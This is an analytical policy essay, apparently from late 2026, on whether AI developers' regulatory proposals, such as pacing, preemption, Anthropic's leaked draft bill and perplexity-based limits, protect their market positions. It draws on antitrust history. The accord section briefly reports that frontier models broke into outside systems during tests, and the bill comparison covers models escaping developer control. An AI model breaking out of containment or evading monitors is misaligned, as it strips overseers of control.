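The standard illustration is a dispute in the American coal industry. A small mining company alleged that the large mines had agreed with the miners' union on wages and welfare payments for the whole industry. The large mines had more machinery and needed fewer miners per ton, so higher wages added less to their costs. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965, in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, that such an agreement could violate antitrust law. The case shows how large firms would profit from raising costs across their industry, but the allegation does not prove that the large mines did this.

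In AI, safeguards could have the same effect as wages. A law requiring developers to screen every request for signs of a cyberattack would cost almost nothing extra for a developer that already does so, but a competitor that screens nothing would have to build a system and run it on every request. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside testers who have roughly an employee's access to the company. A law requiring such evaluators would likewise cost Anthropic less than it would cost a developer that has none.

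It is much less clear that prices would rise. If a Chinese developer outside the rule sells a comparable service, or gives its model away, American developers have little room to charge more, and the proposer mostly pays for its own compliance. Most of the industry also does not seem to have pursued this strategy. Amodei says that until recently most AI companies were pushing for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, without proposing federal rules to replace them.

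### Restricting a substitute: DuPont and CFCs

DuPont began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, in the 1930s. By the 1980s it made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted regulation for about a decade, then supported international limits in September 1986. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

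CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many companies could make. The substitutes DuPont was developing were expected to cost several times as much, and few customers would have bought them while CFCs were legal. A ban would create a market for them, and DuPont was better placed than most competitors to supply it. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that this opportunity helps explain why the company changed its position.

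Others give more weight to the science and to DuPont's fear of lawsuits and of a strict law that applied only in the United States. The timing gives this view some support. In early March 1988 DuPont was still refusing to end CFC production, but it reversed itself within weeks, soon after a panel of scientists reported that ozone had declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, so it could give them up fairly cheaply whatever its reasons. Both explanations can be true, and historians may never be able to tell how much each mattered.

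Whatever DuPont's motives were, the ban worked. A United Nations panel reported in 2023 that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. DuPont's case shows that a rule can serve both its sponsor and the public, and a government would have made a serious mistake if it had rejected limits on CFCs because DuPont stood to profit.

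Governments had two protections that legislators mostly lack with AI. Independent scientists could measure the ozone layer, so governments didn't have to rely on DuPont to assess the danger. The treaty also limited the harmful gases without requiring anyone to buy a particular replacement. That mattered later, because some of the first substitutes also damaged ozone and others turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty to restrict them too.

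### Limits on open-weight models

Open-weight models are a cheap substitute for the models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. That competition grew much stronger in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The State of AI, an online publication, cites a description of the model as approaching American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and says the model prompted an industry letter on open weights. Amazon signed the letter despite investing tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic. Its cloud service sells access to both Claude and open-weight models, so it benefits from a wide choice of both.

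Critics think Anthropic wants to remove this competition. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to letting the makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generics and make it too expensive for any generics to reach the market. It says his plan to let the government block models that fail safety tests is a restriction on open models.

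Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks, and he supports testing them as they approach the frontier. But the same test can affect open-weight and closed models very differently. If a closed model can provide dangerous information about pathogens, its developer can add a filter, watch for misuse, and withdraw the model if the filter fails, but a developer can do none of this after publishing a model's weights. Regulators could therefore reasonably approve a closed model and block an equally capable open-weight one.

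So the same fact that makes open weights dangerous would also give Anthropic an advantage. Regulators could check whether the rule restricts more than the danger requires, for example by asking what a new open-weight model would add to the models people can already download. They would also have to consider foreign models. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, but an American law would not stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China. Such a law might mainly remove American open-weight models, which would do little for safety and leave Anthropic with most of its cheap competition.

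### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to explain why some regulations last. The Baptists gave politicians a moral reason they could state publicly for banning Sunday liquor sales. The bootleggers had money to spend on politics and a reason to keep following the issue after the public lost interest. The two groups didn't need to meet to support the same law.

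But they did not want quite the same thing, since a Baptist would also have liked the police to go after illegal sellers. Such differences can shape the details of a law, as they did after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. Environmentalists wanted cleaner power stations, and eastern mines wanted to keep selling high-sulphur coal. The government ended up requiring expensive equipment to remove sulphur from the smoke of every new coal-fired power station, even those that burned cleaner western coal. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that the rule wasted billions of dollars and could make the air dirtier in places, because it encouraged utilities to keep old power stations running.

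A legislator can look for the points where AI companies disagree with safety advocates who have no AI products to sell. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He welcomes Amodei's outline as a step in the right direction but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. A pause would hurt Anthropic's business, but Amodei also has a reason unrelated to profit, which is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Because of this disagreement, a legislator has reason to ask someone other than Amodei whether a pause is feasible and desirable.

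### Freezing the order of the companies

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, sold about half the cigarettes in the United States when it supported the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids supported the law too. The next two largest cigarette companies, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed it, and opponents nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

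The law gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco, restricted advertising, and required the agency's permission for new products. Cigarettes already on the market in February 2007 could stay there without that permission. Advertising and new products are the main ways for a smaller brand to win smokers from a larger one, so restricting both tends to keep companies' market shares the same. Philip Morris still had about half the market ten years later, but it had held a similar share before the law, so this is only weak evidence that the law protected it. Over the same ten years, the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21% to 14%. Taxes and changing habits explain some of that, but the law is at least compatible with a large gain in public health.

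An agreed slowdown in AI could also keep the companies in the same order. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its closest rival and both advance at the same pace. If both halve their pace, the leader's six-month lead becomes a year. If only the leader halves its pace, the rival catches up in a year. "Slowing the frontier" could describe either arrangement, though they have opposite effects on competition. The effect of a mandatory wait before using a new model to help build the next one would likewise depend on whether the rule also applied to the followers.

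Amodei has described the effect on business in two ways. In his September essay, he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". On X, he wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would slow the very best models but not those catching up, which would hurt the frontier labs' business and help challengers. Both can be true if the leading labs keep their positions relative to one another while smaller developers gain on all of them. In that case, pacing would protect the largest labs mainly from each other, and a bill would have to define who counts as catching up.

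### Whether developers may agree to slow down

An agreement among the developers themselves might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing when they will and won't bring products to market.

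The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met set safety thresholds. Felstead sees little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, and a great deal if they sign a formal agreement. The risk is somewhere in between if each developer makes a separate contract with the same auditor. The commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists.

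Arguing that the agreement was for safety might not help in court. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mostly on people outside the transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general, whom a friendly federal government cannot restrain.

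The safety argument for coordination is that no developer can do much alone. Each might prefer that everyone pause rather than race, but still prefer racing to pausing alone. A developer that pauses alone mostly changes who is in front, and the new leader may be less careful. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

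Antitrust law may also discourage more modest cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released models, possibly because they feared antitrust scrutiny, according to an earlier Lawfare article by Felstead. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that similar fears have kept American developers from responding together to Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American ones. It also notes that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, has no start-ups or smaller companies as members. If the forum's members could lawfully set safety standards together, the companies most likely to suffer from a badly chosen standard would not take part.

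In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for what he called a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, now called SpaceXAI. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, making paid subscriptions less valuable. The evidence of a deal in that article is thin. The executives publicly endorsed a general idea on the same day, which looks more like separate decisions than a binding commitment, although private messages could change that.

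The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation. That objection would have been hard to defend, because the Supreme Court's 1965 coal decision also established that companies may lobby together for a law even if they want it to eliminate competition. Antitrust law therefore protects against a private agreement to limit competition, but not against a self-serving proposal for a law that would do the same.

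Officials have been sceptical of the request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A developer could consistently want both, since it might want a legal way to cooperate until Congress acts. The scope of the exemption matters more. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad one that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Some senators were more receptive, and had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual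 defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A letter could cover the exchange of test results and the conditions for stopping work on a dangerous model, but exclude prices, customers and release dates for ordinary products. The department could withdraw a letter more easily than Congress could repeal an exemption.

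Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold. Companies that obey a legal mandate are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. That gives Amodei a good legal reason to prefer an act of Congress to the agreement between labs that Altman and Brockman have proposed. But the drafting of a statute also matters more, because customers and smaller developers can sue over a private pact that protects the leading labs, while they would have to persuade Congress to change a law that does the same.

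## How weak rules can forestall stricter ones

A company that expects regulation can gain by getting a mild rule in place before a strict one has enough support. The mild rule may be a promise, which can make a law seem unnecessary, or an act of Congress, which can also forbid states to pass anything tougher. Possible examples of each from the autumn of 2026 are an accord between AI companies and the White House, and a bill that Anthropic had drafted.

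### Promising enough to keep a law away

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett studied companies that cut pollution before any law required it, and explained how such voluntary steps can forestall a law. Economists call this preemptive self-regulation. People who want a law have to organise, raise money and lobby, and they may decide the effort isn't worthwhile if companies already do part of what the law would require.

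Suppose a strict AI law would prevent $100 million of harm to the public and cost developers $80 million, and the public would have to spend $30 million campaigning for it. The public would gain $70 million overall, so it campaigns. Now suppose the developers volunteer precautions that cost them $20 million and prevent $75 million of the harm. The law would prevent only another $25 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public doesn't campaign. The developers save $60 million, and the public is $5 million better off than it would have been with the law.

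The public is better off because developers who want to prevent a campaign have to offer at least as much as the campaign would have won. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identified conditions under which everyone benefits from such a bargain. They also found that companies reduced their toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that the reductions were partly a response to the threat of a law.

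But the bargain is only good for the public if people know how much harm the precautions prevent. If the developers say the precautions prevent $75 million in harm and they actually prevent $40 million, the campaign still never starts, and the public is $30 million worse off than it would be with the law. Inspectors can measure a chimney's emissions, but nobody can yet measure how much a safety framework lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

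Developers also have to keep their promise. If they later cut back to precautions that prevent only $20 million of harm, a campaign would be worthwhile again if it still cost $30 million, but not if the public had lost interest and the cost had risen to $90 million.

### Floors and ceilings

Legal preemption is a separate concept with a similar name, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Congress can write a federal standard as a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or as a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

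A federal ceiling would do little harm if Congress knew the best rule, but under deep uncertainty it prevents states from trying alternatives. Suppose each design for an AI safety law has a 30% chance of working well. A single national design then works 30% of the time. If four states try four unrelated designs, there is a 76% chance that at least one works, and other states can then copy the one that does.

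State experimentation is less useful than it sounds, because states tend to try similar things. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the states laboratories of democracy, but finds that their most demanding AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. It may also be hard to tell which design worked, since any law against rare disasters looks successful until one happens.

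There are reasonable arguments for a ceiling. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state's rule about training in effect applies everywhere, even if it is a mistake. Under a federal floor, states can add to a rule that is too weak but can't relax one that is too strict. Someone who mainly fears overregulation therefore has a reason to want a ceiling, even without a financial stake. Bullock adds that only the federal government has the staff and experience to write complicated technical rules, and that it needs to start building that capacity now. That is a good argument for a federal law, but Congress could pass one and still let states add their own rules.

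In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) describes OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026, which would build the federal standard from recent and pending state laws and calls this "reverse federalism". Such a law would use what the states have learned so far, but they would go on learning only if Congress let them keep passing new laws.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

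1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

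The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that skipped its outside audit would break its promise without breaking any law, at least until the Illinois audit requirement begins in 2028. The accord does not override that requirement or any other state law, so it can forestall regulation only by persuading people that regulation is unnecessary.

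*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

The accord only partly fits the theory of preemptive self-regulation, in which companies offer restraint to head off a government that would otherwise regulate them. The timing fits, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests, and demand for a law was rising. But this White House did not want to regulate, and it arranged the accord itself. The accord may have suited the president, who wished to avoid a law, at least as much as it suited the companies, one of which kept asking for a law after signing. Nobody can say whether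 Congress would have moved faster without the accord. The main House bill had already been in committee for two months.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced that bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of its sponsors' June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft has 45 sections, which also cover subjects such as school education and a national research computing resource. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the Act as the legislative text for one part of the draft, and the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) likewise presents it as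 part of the larger framework. Some of the wording is almost unchanged. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026) both treat a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause considerably. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock expected courts to apply that phrase to a law's effects as well as its wording, which would have blocked even laws far removed from catastrophic risk, such as a Texas ban on building systems to make illegal deepfakes. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill blocks only new state duties on outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. Bullock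 had already called this kind of narrow exchange of state rules for federal ones a very reasonable compromise, provided the federal rules were robust. However, the summary does not include the three-year limit, so the narrower preemption may last longer.

The bill has three tiers of duties. Every developer of a model above the 10²⁶ threshold must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must permanently retain a government-licensed evaluator, who assesses whether their precautions are adequate and reports at least every six months. The evaluator would have to weigh a model's benefits against the probability of a catastrophe, on which experts disagree.

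Under the FRONTIER Act, a top-tier developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or not responding to the evaluator's findings. Responding but declining to make the recommended change is not on the bill's list of violations. The bill leaves regulators to decide when a correction is mandatory. ARI summarizes its view of the bill in the title of its paper, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

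### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own confidential bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The description of that draft below is based on Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The FRONTIER Act's terms on court review, other federal powers and state law come from the sponsors' summary, and the rest come from the bill itself.

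| Clause | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Danger needed to block a model | Foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control | Same numbers, with a "present or impending" risk; also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious crimes by an unsupervised model |
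| Who decides | A federal court, after the Commerce Department petitions it; the court defers to neither the department nor the evaluators | The Secretary of Commerce, whose order takes effect at once; the developer can then seek a hearing and court review |
| Other federal powers | No other agency or official may suspend a model | No other federal route for restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk |
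| Rulemaking | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model | A new under secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks and reviews them yearly; can raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them |
| Evaluators | Register with the department and certify themselves | Need a licence, which requires independence from the industry and which the government can revoke |
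| State law | Overrides frontier AI laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting; also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides new duties on the same three subjects |

Many critics objected to how dangerous a model must be before the government can block it, but Anthropic's proposal and the FRONTIER Act set nearly the same threshold. Critics who prefer the Act therefore need a different objection. Under either text, the government could not block a model because it could help a thief steal $900 million in one attack. Anthropic took its figures from California law, which uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for and report. Figures that work for that purpose may be too high when the government has to prove that a model meets them before stopping it.

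Under the rulemaking clause in Anthropic's draft, only Congress could tighten the requirements, and states could not fill the gap. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, thinks a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve. Bullock argued in July that the power to write detailed regulations is perhaps the greatest advantage a federal law has over state laws.

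The FRONTIER Act is not perfectly flexible either, because its under secretary can use the thresholds to release developers from the law but never to bring more in. That is defensible while training runs keep growing, but it would be a handicap if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

On evaluators, Bullock predicts that without licensing, auditors will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

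### Stopping a model first and arguing later

Who decides matters most when officials are unsure. Suppose a released model may have a dangerous flaw. If the flaw is real, each day the model stays online brings a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion a day. Withdrawing the model costs its developer and users $50 million a day, whether or not the flaw is real. Withdrawal is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the flaw is real is more than 5%. If the chance is 10%, each day spent persuading a judge costs $100 million in expected harm and saves only $50 million.

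Judges usually want better evidence than a 10% chance. Anthropic's draft would also have told the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the example, the judge would have instructions to count the $50 million and none to count the $100 million. A judge would presumably consider the danger anyway when deciding whether it was imminent, but the wording would favour the developer in close cases.

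The example also shows why a developer might want a judge involved. If an official withdraws a model for political reasons, the chance of a real flaw may be close to zero, and nearly all of the $50 million a day is waste. Anthropic had recently faced this risk with the June export-control order against Claude Fable 5, which Bullock thought rested on potentially questionable legal powers. Such a company has an honest reason to fear giving the Secretary of Commerce a faster way to withdraw models.

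The FRONTIER Act deals with abuse differently. A first order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only with a fresh finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the first order. It can also demand an expedited hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can go to court afterward. These protections are substantial, but most of them come after the model has gone offline. A wrongful 45-day order would cost $2.25 billion in the example, which a large company could survive but a small one might not.

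### The criticism and Anthropic's reply

Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He says its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research are good and improve on the FRONTIER Act. But he sees the draft overall as a victory for Anthropic's business interests over its safety concerns. He worries most that a weak federal law could end the opportunity for strong laws, which he thinks Congress and the states are more ready to pass after a summer of incidents.

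Mowshowitz objects most to the blocking clause. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters could not be undone. He also notes that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Hashim quotes his broader criticism that Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it worries about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

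Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied within days that federal law should override state law on AI safety only in exchange for a very strong national standard, and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He said the company would rewrite the clause to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also defended including preemption on political grounds, saying that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a law that doesn't limit anyone's power to regulate.

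Cimino said that courts should be able to block a model quickly, as they can act quickly when a workplace is dangerous, and that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz points out that under workplace law a judge can issue a temporary order before the company hears of the case. If Anthropic's bill worked that way, the delay might be hours, and much of the practical difference from the FRONTIER Act would disappear. Cimino added that the draft left the government's national security powers and export controls intact. That appears to conflict with the reported clause barring every other agency from suspending a model. The June order relied on export controls, so the bill's text would have to resolve the conflict.

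Amodei himself answered Calvin in October, and in his November essay he defended Anthropic's record of sacrifices for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes sacrifices its own interests to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. Such a record can make a company more trustworthy in general without improving a particular clause.

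### What the draft says about motive

Two companies with different motives would have written most of the same bill. A company that wanted light regulation would want judges rather than officials to issue blocking orders, evaluators to work without licences, and the department to have no power to write new standards. A company that wanted strict regulation but feared a hostile administration would want the same terms, because officials could use blocking orders, licences and standards to punish a company they disliked.

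The clause against state legislatures and courts is more informative, since fear of federal officials does not explain it. A business interest in having fewer regulators would explain it, as would Cimino's account that the company wrote the clause too broadly while trying to win votes for a federal law. The leaked text doesn't show which explanation is right, and people at Anthropic may have had more than one of these motives.

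The episode is better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to accept. Cimino said that some of the company's ideas, such as those on pacing, were still too new to write into legislation. Mowshowitz replies that a bill offered as a starting point shows what a company is asking for, and that Anthropic appeared content with a compromise he finds unacceptable. Lobbyists normally start by asking for more than they expect to get, but Anthropic started by asking for less on evaluators, rulemaking and blocking than a bipartisan bill already contained. The public found out only because someone leaked the text.

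The draft was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public statements. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology develops, but its own draft gave the Commerce Department no power to update safety standards. In June 2026, the company said that state rules should stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal (Quartz, 2026). Any bill that faithfully translated the proposal would meet that condition, however weak the proposal was.

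The draft did not forestall stricter rules, because it never became law and the criticism moved Anthropic towards a stronger position. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that any federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that complying with a federal AI law should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. Six weeks earlier, his company's draft had been a ceiling for rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, the main subjects of the existing state laws.

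He may have changed his mind, or he may have held this view all along and disliked the draft's wording. "Primarily" and "most areas" still allow some ceilings. The next bill's wording will matter more than the essay, particularly whether the bill lets a state require a stricter audit than the federal one and lets a state court stop a dangerous model.

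## Choosing the measure: the dispute over perplexity

A limit on how capable AI may become needs a measure of capability, and the choice of measure can determine which company reaches the limit first. Training compute, the measure in the state laws, is becoming less useful for this purpose. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in early December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That would put them below the state thresholds.

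On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity, as a basis for limits that all frontier developers would share. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his objections on 4 December. Both men work for companies that would gain or lose from the choice of measure, but outsiders can check much of the technical argument.

### Log-loss and perplexity

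In pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by giving a probability to every candidate. The log-loss for one prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is zero if that probability is 1, and it rises without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss.

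Suppose a text has three tokens.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Third | 0.125 | 2.079 |

The average log-loss is 1.386, so the perplexity is *e* to the power of 1.386, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI reports average log-loss, which it calls log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its models gave the right token a typical probability (geometric mean) of 37% at 0.99 and 47% at 0.76.

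A model with lower perplexity is usually more capable, but there are exceptions even when no one tries to manipulate the measure. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate. Suppose every guess is between two tokens. A cautious model always assigns the right token a probability of 51%, so its first choice is always right, and its average log-loss is 0.67. A confident model assigns the right token 99% in nine out of ten guesses and 10% in the other. Its first choice is wrong a tenth of the time, but its average log-loss is only 0.24.

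### Whose text, and whose tokens

The score depends on the test text, because some text is easier to predict. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal source code (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026) and Anthropic tests its models on Anthropic's code, so the two companies' scores can't be compared directly. Kaplan warned that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). The difference is large enough that a shared limit of 0.70 on the raw scores would have prohibited every Claude model ever released, since even the first, from March 2023, scored 0.313 on Anthropic's test.

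The way a model cuts text into tokens also affects its score. Suppose two models give a short passage the same overall probability, 1 in 64, so they predict it equally well. One cuts the passage into three tokens and the other into six.

| | Three tokens | Six tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-loss | 4.159 | 4.159 |
| Log-loss per token | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| Perplexity per token | 4 | 2 |
| Log-loss per character, if the passage has 12 characters | 0.347 | 0.347 |

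A rule against models with a perplexity below 3 would stop the second model and allow the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the difference. Different ways of splitting text into tokens create systematic differences in perplexity, and Taylor and McCoy developed a correction for this in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*.

On the day of Pachocki's proposal, David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Unless the limit were adjusted for this difference, Anthropic would appear much closer to it than it is. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment is easy, but Manheim's complaint was that a company proposing a common rule in good faith should not leave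 its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

OpenAI's own series may have the same flaw. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and the uncorrected scores would understate the progress since GPT-4.

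### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. If that is right, better prediction should give early warning of new abilities, including those nobody is testing for. Models soon reach top marks on an ordinary benchmark, but their predictions, which perplexity measures, can keep improving. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they reward a model for solving problems and behaving as intended.

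Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. He also expects the main ways of auditing a model's behaviour to work less well by then. He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

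OpenAI is already close to that range. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. Another drop of the same size would bring the score almost to 0.70. But Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

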